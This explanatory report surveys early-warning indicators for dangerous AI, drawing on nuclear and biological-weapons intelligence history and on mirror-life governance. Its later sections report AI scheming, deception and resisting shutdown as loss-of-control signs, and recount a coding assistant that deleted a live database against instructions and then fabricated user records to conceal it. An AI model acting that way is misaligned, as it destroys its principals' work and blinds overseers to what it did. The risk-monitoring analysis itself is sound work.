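Analysts assumed Iraq was guilty and interpreted the tubes to fit. Most people assume an AI company is building a product, which is usually true. If they also interpreted evidence to fit their assumption, they would miss real dangers more often than they raised false alarms, as analysts did when they explained away the calcium.

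The remedy is to investigate both explanations before choosing one. If a company trains a model to work for a month without supervision, an analyst could ask whether any customer has a month-long job for it. This check is weaker for AI than it was for calcium, because ordinary industry had no use for calcium that pure, while AI companies often build general abilities before looking for customers. The check might work better for a model trained to avoid its operators' monitoring, since few customers would want one, although safety researchers might train one to study it.

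### Parts and assembly

Iraq had tubes but no centrifuge programme, and Libya had centrifuge parts that it couldn't get working. In both cases, analysts who treated the parts as a working system overestimated the danger. It would be risky to feel equally reassured because AI methods haven't yet been combined. Libya's engineers had to learn skills that no shipment could supply, but a programmer who gets three AI methods working together can send the finished code to anyone. The first group may need months to combine the methods, while a second group that receives the code may need only an afternoon to get it running.

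AI evaluators have an advantage over the analysts who studied Iraq's nuclear programme, because they can combine published methods and test the result directly. CIA contractors spun the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy to see whether they were strong enough for a centrifuge, but the results deepened the dispute between the agencies, and no test of a tube could show what Iraq's engineers were able to build with it. Code is easy to copy, so an AI evaluator's result is a better guide to what other groups could achieve. The evaluator would have to keep a dangerous combination from leaking, and a failed test would prove little, since another team might combine the methods more skilfully.

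### Purchases and people

Much of the best evidence in these cases came from people with direct access, including the engineer at Bitterfeld, the Iraqi defectors and the sources inside Khan's network. They could explain what a part was for, which analysts usually couldn't tell from photographs and customs records. But a single source can mislead analysts. Before the 2003 war, British and American agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, largely because of one informant. British officers had no direct access to him until well after the war, and no one has found evidence of the laboratories he described.

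Purchases are likely to reveal less about AI than they did about centrifuges. Chips have to be shipped, but a planning method or a finished model can cross a border without a shipment to trace. An employee who knows what a company is combining, and why, could tell analysts more than a long record of its purchases. AI analysts may also gain access more easily than the Americans did in Germany, where they had to wait for an army to advance, because a government can require a company to let inspectors question its staff and test its systems.

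## Biological weapons and mirror life

A state that wants a nuclear weapon usually has to build a large, unusual facility such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. A biological weapons programme can fit into a few ordinary buildings and use the same equipment as vaccine plants and breweries. It depends mainly on knowledge. Much of the science is in open journals, but some of the practical skill can be learned only by working in a laboratory. In these respects biology is probably a closer comparison for AI than nuclear technology is, although training the largest AI models still takes an enormous data centre.

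### Biopreparat, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and made some medical products. It also secretly ran a large part of the biggest biological weapons programme in history.

Western analysts had some evidence of Soviet weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. But even an analyst who correctly concluded in 1979 that the anthrax had leaked from the laboratory would have looked into the army's laboratories,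 and might never have looked at a drug company.

Biopreparat had been operating for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Western agencies had largely failed to recognise what Biopreparat was until he told them. When American and British officials visited some of its sites in January 1991, their hosts offered civilian explanations for what they saw. Without Pasechnik's information, the visitors would hardly have known which explanations to doubt. Insiders may matter as much for detecting dangerous AI research, and AI companies have already had whistleblowers.

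The first strong evidence of Iraq's biological weapons programme was a purchase. From 1991 to 1995, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that the country had done only a little defensive research. Early in 1995 the inspectors established, with help from foreign governments and suppliers, that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, mostly in 1988. Laboratories use growth medium to grow bacteria, and Iraq said it was for hospitals. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, far longer than the medium keeps. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It did not admit to putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

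An order for growth medium is almost worthless as evidence, because every hospital places one. Iraq's order was damning because the inspectors knew roughly how much hospitals needed, and it was for far more. The aluminium tubes that later misled the CIA failed this check, since Iraq's rockets accounted for them. Ordinary demand for AI chips has no comparable ceiling, so a company that buys ten times as many as it needs today may just be expecting more customers. The growth medium was also a late sign, since the inspectors were reconstructing a purchase made seven years earlier.

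The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had tried biological weapons first. In the summer of 1993, its members tried to spread anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and scientists identified the anthrax only years later, in a stored sample.

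In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, and police at first suspected a local man who had called for help. Late that year police scientists found sarin residue in soil near one of Aum's compounds, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the finding on New Year's Day. Police were preparing a raid on the group for 22 March, but it attacked the Tokyo subway two days before that date. American intelligence officials later told a Senate inquiry that they hadn't been following the group.

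Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The group had money, trained scientists and years in which the police largely left it alone, partly because Japanese law protected religious organisations. Its biological work still failed, in large part because its members lacked practical skill. This offers some reassurance that published knowledge alone won't take an amateur far. However, Danzig and colleagues compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, because a group that fails harmlessly several times may still succeed later. The failed anthrax attack would have been an excellent leading indicator if anyone had recognised it, because it showed the group's intent while it still lacked the ability to carry it out.

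### A warning about something nobody has built

Soviet, Iraqi and Japanese biological weapons already existed by the time the people looking for them understood the evidence they had seen, but scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had created it.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. *Mirror life* means organisms built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one because it proceeds in small steps, while this change would require reversing all of an organism's molecules at once.

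In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They also published a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

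*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that the worry about mirror life is about combined progress in two fields. Some chemists make mirror versions of single molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which might therefore make long-lasting drugs. Other researchers are trying to build an ordinary living cell from non-living parts to learn more about how cells work. Neither purpose requires a mirror organism. But if biologists learn to build an ordinary cell and chemists can supply mirror versions of all its parts, someone could build a mirror cell in the same way.

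Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. The technical report gives a range of 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) puts the cost at about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by RAND in November, still gives 10 to 30 years. That was nearly two years after the 2024 warning, but a range that wide can stay the same over such a period. The range also depends on research continuing on roughly its current course, so it could prove too long if AI speeds up laboratory work.

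### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or experiments, and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue. They opposed permitting or funding research that aims to create mirror bacteria, even bacteria with built-in safeguards, because once those existed, removing the safeguards would be comparatively easy and other groups could copy the method. They also wanted to prevent two earlier steps, making a complete set of mirror genes and making a complete set of mirror proteins, so that anyone attempting a mirror cell would still face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

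That last requirement serves to preserve lead time. A ban on the finished organism alone would let researchers come within a few months of creating it, and a government that discovered a violation would then have a few months to respond.

*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) agrees that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but criticizes the warning for saying little about which earlier research was acceptable. Two of the paper's five writers had been among the 38. The warning could be read as allowing everything up to the last trivial step, or as forbidding most of biochemistry, since almost any finding might eventually help someone make the bacteria.

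Evans and colleagues therefore looked for barriers that no scientist could cross without noticing. They took human gene editing as their model. Researchers in that field have for fifty years observed a line between changing a living patient's cells and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. A rule that permits editing only for "serious" diseases is weaker, because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. For mirror life, they suggested five possible barriers. The earliest is making an ordinary ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, from scratch. The latest is making a mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory, which they thought was dangerously close to the bottom of the slope.

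They didn't endorse any one barrier, but they thought that making a mirror ribosome could serve as the forbidden step for now. No mirror cell could live without one, and it would be obvious when somebody had made one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists already consider this a red line. But a mirror ribosome would also be useful. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it for manufacturing if nobody ever put it into a cell.

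Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to make a mirror ribosome and is also the best-known critic of early limits on mirror-life research. Zhu (2025) argues that mirror life is too distant to justify such limits, and compares them to banning alternating current before cities had electricity. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long, the longest anyone had reported. It has been working on a highly simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, and researchers don't yet know how to assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells.

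He has a professional interest in the answer, but his figures are good evidence that the end product is far away. They are weaker evidence about how long it will take to get there, because a working mirror ribosome would make later proteins much easier to produce, which is why Zhu wants one for drug discovery.

Zhu also doubts that the danger is well understood. Some sugars on cell surfaces vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA do, so immune systems might react more strongly to mirror bacteria than to single mirror molecules. Fady wants laboratories to test this directly, which they could do without making anything close to a mirror organism. One speaker at a US National Academies workshop thought it was too early to choose any measures for reducing the risk.

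### Whether a checkpoint would give enough warning

Zhu would update the rules as knowledge grows, and proposes a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He reasons that a mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to legislate. Gillum and Daemmrich, in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, describe similar leading indicators, which they call "evidence gates". These are scientific milestones chosen in advance, each of which would trigger a reassessment.

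Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this approach in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They see few reliable early warning signs, and they point out that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. But Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author of the 2024 warning, told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list everything that has to happen before someone can build a mirror cell. Both views can be right if researchers know the steps but can't count on seeing someone take them. A laboratory might not publish its work, and most of the early steps also have medical uses, so they reveal little about anyone's aims.

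The amount of warning Zhu's checkpoint would give depends on how far mirror chemistry has advanced by then. Suppose that biologists build an ordinary cell in 2038. If chemists can make only a third of the mirror parts by that point, the rest might take another fifteen years, which is plenty of time to pass a law. If mirror drugs have become a big business and most of the parts are on sale, the remaining work might take two years. Zhu wants mirror chemistry to continue freely, so he can't assume that it will still be far behind when the checkpoint arrives. A better indicator would track both fields together and trigger a reassessment when either passes a certain point, or earlier if both are advancing quickly.

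A further objection concerns people who ignore the rules. A RAND physical scientist, replying to Evans and colleagues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), notes that people bent on mass killing could not do the foundational research alone and would need legitimate laboratories to do most of it. The scientist therefore wants researchers to stop far enough short of a mirror organism that no outsider could finish the work, even if that means giving up some useful science. The argument is strong if the danger is as bad as Adamala and colleagues fear, but if Zhu is right about the immune system, stopping that early may give up too much.

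### What funders and governments had done by late 2026

Scientists writing in *Science* in 1992, 32 years before the 2024 warning, said that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and urged anyone thinking of making them to consider this before starting. Funders still supported the work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as *Danger in the mirror* recounts, and Chinese and European funders supported related projects. The 2024 warning came with a detailed analysis by specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields, and some of its signatories could have built mirror cells themselves.

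Several American funders have said that they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy for stopping high-risk research in the life sciences. The policy bars federal funding for mirror life research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Violators can lose federal funding for new life sciences work for up to five years. Controlling privately funded research would take an act of Congress. The same report found that no government had yet banned mirror life research by law.

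The American policy is more lenient towards AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to have a group of agencies monitor AI use in biology rather than cut off its funding.

It is too early to say that the warning has worked. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, but Kalra and colleagues wrote that same month that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. If no one has built a mirror cell by 2040, the reason may be restraint, or it may be that the chemistry was as hard as Zhu says.

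### Which of these conditions AI has

AI meets only some of the conditions that the mirror life warning depended on. Biologists can say exactly what a mirror cell is, so they can work backwards to the steps needed to make one. AI experts could do the same for an intrusion into a power network, but not yet for a loss of control.

The research community was also small enough that a few dozen people included many of those best placed to build a mirror cell, and they could persuade one another not to. In AI, a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an agreement among them would cover much of the danger. It wouldn't cover the far larger number of programmers who can combine published methods with downloaded models.

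The biggest difference between mirror life and AI is probably what people would have to give up. Mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. Biologists can forgo mirror bacteria and keep the valuable mirror molecules, which chemists can make without the bacteria. AI companies mostly want to combine abilities, because a customer will pay more for one system that remembers, plans and acts than for three tools that someone has to connect. A ban on combining abilities would prohibit much of what the industry sells.

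There is also less time to act on a warning about AI. When biologists warned about mirror life, it was at least ten years away and there was nothing to withdraw from use. Companies already sell AI systems that combine memory, planning and the use of other software, so a warning about AI has to concern the next increase in what these systems can do, which may be months away.

Researchers who specialize in one part of a system can miss the dangers of the whole. The biologists overcame this weakness, and it is easier to fix in AI. A University of Minnesota geneticist who had worked on mirror cells wrote in a reply to Evans and colleagues that she had been working on one part of the problem and wasn't equipped to judge how the whole might affect health or the environment. Although she also worked on biosafety, she missed the early signs until people from other fields showed her the evidence.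 A specialist in AI memory is in much the same position. An AI company could ask people who defend power networks or investigate fraud to review its research plans before it combines the results, which would cost very little compared with training a model.

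## Lists of warning signs drawn up in advance

Biologists can list what someone would have to make before they could make a mirror cell. Nuclear inspectors have a much longer list of this kind for nuclear weapons. In the late 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency drafted the Physical Model, a reference work that describes every known process for making weapons-usable material. For each process, it lists the equipment, materials and techniques an inspector might find, and grades each as a strong, medium or weak indicator.

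### What the grades mean

In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues define the grades by whether an activity needs the indicator and whether finding it proves the activity.

| Grade | Does the activity need it? | Does finding it prove the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | No |
| Weak | No | No |

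Inspectors could tell whether a suspected activity was under way from either the presence or the absence of a strong indicator, so few real objects can qualify. A medium indicator is something the activity requires first, and inspectors learn more from its absence than from its presence. Iraq's aluminium tubes would have been a weak indicator of centrifuge building, because centrifuges can be made from other materials and Iraq used the same tubes in its rockets.

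The table has no row for signs that would prove an activity but aren't necessary for it. A finished carbon-fibre centrifuge rotor is an example. Finding one would prove the activity, but not finding one would be weak evidence against it, because a state could make its rotors from steel.

### Working through one acquisition path

Inspectors use the Physical Model to work out how a particular state might get material for a bomb. They gather what they know about the state's nuclear industry, map the possible paths to that material, judge whether the state could manage each step, and estimate how long each path would take. A path counts as plausible if the state could obtain roughly enough material for one bomb within five years. At each step, the state might produce its own raw uranium, divert material it has declared, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or import material secretly.

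Suppose a country has a uranium mine and a declared plant that turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, but no declared enrichment plant. It could mine more ore than it reports, convert the extra ore at the declared plant, and enrich the gas in a secret building. If the centrifuges take four years to build and nine months to produce enough material, and the gas is ready before they are, this path takes four years and nine months. It therefore stays on the inspectors' list, but it would drop off if the engineers needed another six months.

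The analysis depends heavily on an estimate of how fast other people can learn. Renda and colleagues consider the timing its hardest part, because a task that is quick for an experienced country may be slow for a beginner.

The evidence also gets worse at later stages. Satellites can photograph the mine, and inspectors can visit the declared plant. To find the secret building, inspectors would depend on trade records, scientific papers and tip-offs. A small enrichment plant may be very hard to spot before it starts operating. The state could spread its orders across several suppliers, mix them with legitimate purchases, and control what its scientists publish.

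### Criticism of the weighting

Reed and Feldman (2021), in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value*, define the grades differently from Renda and colleagues, by how specific an indicator is to one step of the process. A centrifuge plant needs uranium hexafluoride, but other kinds of plant do too, so the gas is a medium indicator under Renda and colleagues' definition and probably a weak one under Reed and Feldman's. Yet an inspector who found it somewhere unexpected would always want to know why it was there.

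Reed and Feldman would therefore give each indicator separate scores for how specific it is to a step, how necessary it is, and how relevant it is to nuclear work in general. The gas would score low for specificity and high for general relevance. Maraging steel, a strong alloy, would score low for necessity because carbon fibre can replace it in a rotor.

Reed and Feldman also object that the Physical Model mostly describes industrial plants in operation. Workers use a filament winder, a machine that can wind carbon fibre into rotors, to make centrifuges before they are installed, so it would never be found in the enrichment plant itself. Someone who knew only what a working plant looks like could miss it. They want to arrange the indicators by phase, from early research to closure, which would also make lead times easier to estimate.

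A list of warning signs for AI could use the same separate scores. Long memory, for example, might score high for necessity as a requirement for a month-long intrusion, but low for specificity because office assistants need it too. The five-year test would have to shrink to about six months, which would make small errors in timing matter even more. The larger problem is still that nobody can write a complete list of the paths to dangerous AI systems.

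### Carnegie's nuclear firewall

With the Physical Model, an inspector can recognise a centrifuge plant but can't tell whether its owner wants reactor fuel or bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't help much, since it doesn't define a nuclear weapon or specify what evidence would show that a state is trying to build one. In *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) tried to fill this gap for the Carnegie Endowment. They separate activities strongly associated with weapons, which governments should discourage, from those fully consistent with peaceful use, which governments should help. They judge activities in between by how open the state is about them and what reassurance it offers.

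An analyst first asks whether a single activity makes sense for its stated purpose, given its scale, cost and materials. Governments already do this routinely. The newer step is to compare the whole programme with a template of what nearly every genuine civil programme does. If a country says it enriches uranium for power stations, for example, it should also have plans for a power station, a safety regulator and rules on liability for accidents. Dalton and colleagues found that the absence of such things can be better evidence of purpose than anything the country has built.

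International inspectors already check whether a state's declarations are complete and correct. The firewall adds three tests: *compatibility*, whether each activity fits its stated purpose; *consistency*, whether the programme has the usual features of a civil one; and *cohesion*, how closely separate activities are connected and whether together they cover most of the known elements of a weapons programme.

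Cohesion is the nuclear warning sign closest to convergence, and it probably carries over best to AI. It could also have helped analysts assess Iraq's tubes, since Iraq hadn't bought the other parts of a centrifuge. At an AI company, an analyst could check whether the memory, planning and security teams have begun to share code and test their work together.

The template of a normal programme is harder to apply to AI. Civil nuclear power has had decades to settle into common habits, while AI companies' habits change from year to year, and a missing safety department may only mean that a company is new. A determined cheat can also copy a template, which Dalton and colleagues recognised when they asked for a framework that would resist gaming. The firewall is also meant mainly to assess a programme's purpose, and a company with paying customers, sensible prices and excellent documentation could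 still lose control of what it built.

### Canaries for human-level AI

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone tried to make a list specifically for AI. They started with what AI couldn't do and proposed looking for advances that would make many others easier. They called these advances "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They wanted warning of AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental skills that economically useful work requires.

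The researchers interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, philosophy, neuroscience and animal cognition. They asked, for example, what deep learning, the method behind today's models, would never be able to do. They then rewrote each limitation the experts named as a milestone. If an expert said that models couldn't learn continuously from new data, "continual learning" went on the list. The final list had 34 milestones, including common sense, grammar, causal reasoning and conscious perception.

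Next they drew a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make the second more likely. The two milestones with the most outgoing arrows became canaries. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break information into abstract, reusable pieces, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. The other was flexible memory itself, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. They reasoned, for example, that a system can't carry out a strategy with long delays between action and reward unless it remembers what it did.

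The method called for a varied group of experts to draw the map together. In this trial the two researchers drew it alone, and they described the results as preliminary. A few months later, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, used the same interviews and named three canaries, adding "positing unobservables", the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. Since the interviews hadn't changed, the extra canary must have come from how the researchers drew or read the map.

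AI has clearly passed several of the 34 milestones since then. Models write grammatical prose, follow the characters in a long story, answer open questions about pictures, and find mathematical proofs. Continual learning is harder to judge. A model can save notes and consult them later, but that isn't the same as learning from experience after training. Researchers haven't agreed on a test for conscious perception, so it can't serve as an indicator.

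The canaries seem to have given little warning. Symbol-like representation was supposed to come before grammar and mathematical reasoning, but it is a property of a model's inner workings, so researchers can still disagree about whether a model has it long after anyone can see the model doing mathematics. Flexible memory has a similar problem, because saved notes arguably satisfy the definition without showing that the other milestones on the map are close.

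This is one small trial. The later paper added a second kind of canary that may be more useful, the bottleneck, which is a milestone that must be reached before an important later one. For election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone suggested finding bottlenecks by asking people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. Their example was clumsy conversation, since people often stop talking to an account once they realise it is automated. AI systems now converse fluently, so that obstacle has largely gone. For attacks on power networks, analysts could ask the hackers whom companies hire to test their defences which part of the job AI still does badly.

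Cremer and Whittlestone recognised that their map has no timings, so it can't show whether a canary would give five years' warning or five weeks'. They preferred to name too many canaries rather than too few, accepting false alarms because they thought misses would do more harm. They also worried that a good map of what AI still lacks would help researchers build the missing parts. That risk is hard to avoid with any public list of this kind.

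### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

Another way to choose indicators is to ask forecasters what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute selects questions by how much an answer would shift a forecast. The method resembles asking for a likelihood ratio, but it also accounts for how likely each answer is.

A simple version of the calculation starts with a forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. For each possible question about the next two years, the forecaster estimates the chance that the answer will be yes, and what the 10% would become after a yes and after a no. To get the average shift, the forecaster multiplies the size of each change by the probability of that answer and adds the two results. The figures below are invented.

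| Will an AI system, within two years… | Chance of yes | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finish a week-long software project alone? | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.9 points |
| break into a realistic test network over several weeks, alone? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| seize control of a national power grid? | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |

A yes to the power grid question would be by far the most alarming, but the forecaster is almost sure the answer will be no, so analysts would probably learn little from spending two years on it. The software question is weak because the forecaster already expects a yes. The intrusion question is the best of the three, and even a no would halve the forecast. A tree adds further questions under each answer, since the best question to ask after a successful intrusion may differ from the best one after a failed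 intrusion.

The method can't correct a forecaster's mistaken idea of how AI works, because the same person supplies every number. People may also be wrong about how they would react. A forecaster who says a warning sign would raise their estimate from 10% to 30% might find reasons to raise it only to 12% when the sign appears. Writing the numbers down beforehand at least makes the discrepancy visible.

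Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, want conditional questions for a different reason. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular policy would change that probability, so the researchers would ask forecasters how it would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. An indicator chosen this way could help officials decide what to do as well as how much to worry.

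### Seven signs of losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the most direct adaptation of Cold War warning lists to AI in February 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote it after four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. It has seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming, meaning secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate
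- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that fitted the training tasks but is wrong elsewhere
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

They also propose six warning levels, shortened here.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
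| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across products, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They report that all seven indicators have already appeared, in real products as well as experiments, so the level must be at least 2. Beyond that, two careful people could read the same table and disagree by two levels, as one of the paper's examples shows. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide what it had done. The paper classifies this as deception, self-preservation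 and scheming. The incident was isolated, which suggests level 2, but it combined two or more indicators in one system, which is enough for level 3. It also met every condition listed for level 4 except that such incidents be widespread.

The seven indicators describe how a finished system behaves, so they can't warn that someone is about to combine separate research results. They might still give early warning of a loss of control, if weak systems misbehave in the same ways before strong ones do. Like Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack, the coding assistant would then be a sign of the problem at a time when it could do only limited harm.

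But none of the seven indicators measures how powerful a system is. A lie from a simple customer-service program would count the same as an identical lie from a system able to run a month-long intrusion. People have already seen all seven, so a list that only records whether each has happened can give no further warning. It would be more useful to record how often each happens. If a company's assistants deceived their users in one task in 10,000 in January and one in 1,000 by June, that would be worth an alarm. The full criteria for level 3 do mention indicators that become more frequent or more sophisticated, which is probably the best part of the scheme.

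Some of the evidence is also too broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give insecure code as an example of AI pursuing the wrong goal, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so without their rate for comparison, the figure is weak evidence that people are losing control of AI.

By level 4, companies may already have deployed the system widely, and it may act faster than people can respond. A government that wanted early warning would therefore have to act at level 2 or 3, where the evidence is ambiguous.

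### RAND's indicators and the decisions they inform

Sarma and colleagues arranged their indicators around questions on which forecasters disagree. They proposed tracking how well AI reasons about unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it automates, how much it raises productivity, how much companies spend on training it, and what it can do in areas such as cyber attack and biology. For instance, if models stopped improving as training runs grew more expensive, that would support the view that current methods will reach a limit. Evidence that AI systems had begun to propose new directions for AI research would support the view that progress will accelerate.

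The review matches different decisions to different signs. Before a model is released, safety measures should respond to what it can do. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses, if the government has built the programmes in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. This is more practical than using one sign for every decision, because a sign that justifies tighter security may be irrelevant to unemployment insurance.

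Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid progress is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies can measure this best, but each has reasons not to publish its figures while competitors keep theirs private. The measure also needs a definition. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code but people choose every experiment, someone could put the automated share of research at 90% or 30%, depending on what they count.

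Lists like this also go out of date quickly. The summary of indicators in the review, published in April 2026, puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to resist memorisation. An earlier chapter reports that one model had scored roughly 85% by 20 February. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and suggest tracking several indicators continuously.

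### Whether a sign should trigger a fixed response

Once an indicator appears, officials can either carry out a response they agreed on beforehand or meet to decide what the indicator means. In another Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for agreeing on the response beforehand. A *tripwire* is an ability serious enough to require strong safeguards, and a company commits in advance to delay any model that has the ability until those safeguards are in place. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

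In his view, a good tripwire has a believable route to harm, might be crossed fairly soon, and has a clear test. The potential damage must also be very large, so he looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must be difficult to put in place, because companies can adopt easy ones without waiting for a tripwire.

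He proposed six tripwires. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. Two more cover cyber attacks, one covers much cheaper political persuasion, and the last covers AI that can do the work of a leading company's research teams. He leaves general planning, coordination and evasion of oversight for future work, although these abilities would matter most when separate advances combine. He thinks the AI research tripwire would partly cover them, since such research requires long and complicated projects.

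For each tripwire he describes a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could practically run. For the amateur weapons case, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. Running this test would be slow and expensive, so companies would normally use easier ones. A model that failed those would be unlikely to pass the limit eval.

A tripwire set at the limit eval is a red line, so early warning has to come from the easier tests. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build strong protection against theft. If it starts only when a model crosses the tripwire, the model must sit unused for 18 months, and rivals may not wait. The commitment to hold the model back until the protection is ready helps mainly by giving the company a reason to start building when models begin to pass the easier tests.

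Sarma and colleagues are wary of tying automatic responses to indicators. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify, that people will dispute their significance once they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use indicators to organise regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary, without committing anyone to a particular action.

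Past inaction is weaker evidence against advance promises than it looks, because hardly anyone had promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam. The lack of reaction may even show what happens without promises. The objection about unforeseen circumstances is stronger. A company that had promised in 2020 to halt work when a model could hold a fluent conversation would have stopped for a poor reason.

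The same RAND review also recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, including the multiweek software projects and the 50% share of automated research mentioned earlier. Both sides therefore want warning signs named in advance, but they disagree about whether a sign should trigger a response or only a reassessment.

It seems sensible to make a response automatic only if it causes little disruption. Extra testing or a confidential notice to the government could follow automatically, while a long halt in research might deserve a meeting first. Karnofsky could reasonably reply that burdensome safeguards are the ones people will postpone without a commitment. A compromise is to set a deadline for the meeting and a default if it reaches no decision. For example, a company might withhold a model for 60 days after the model crosses a threshold, and for longer unless the reviewers agree that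 the safeguards are adequate.

### What officials do when a sign appears

RAND tested how officials might behave in such a meeting by running an exercise called Two Moonshots six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked for government support.

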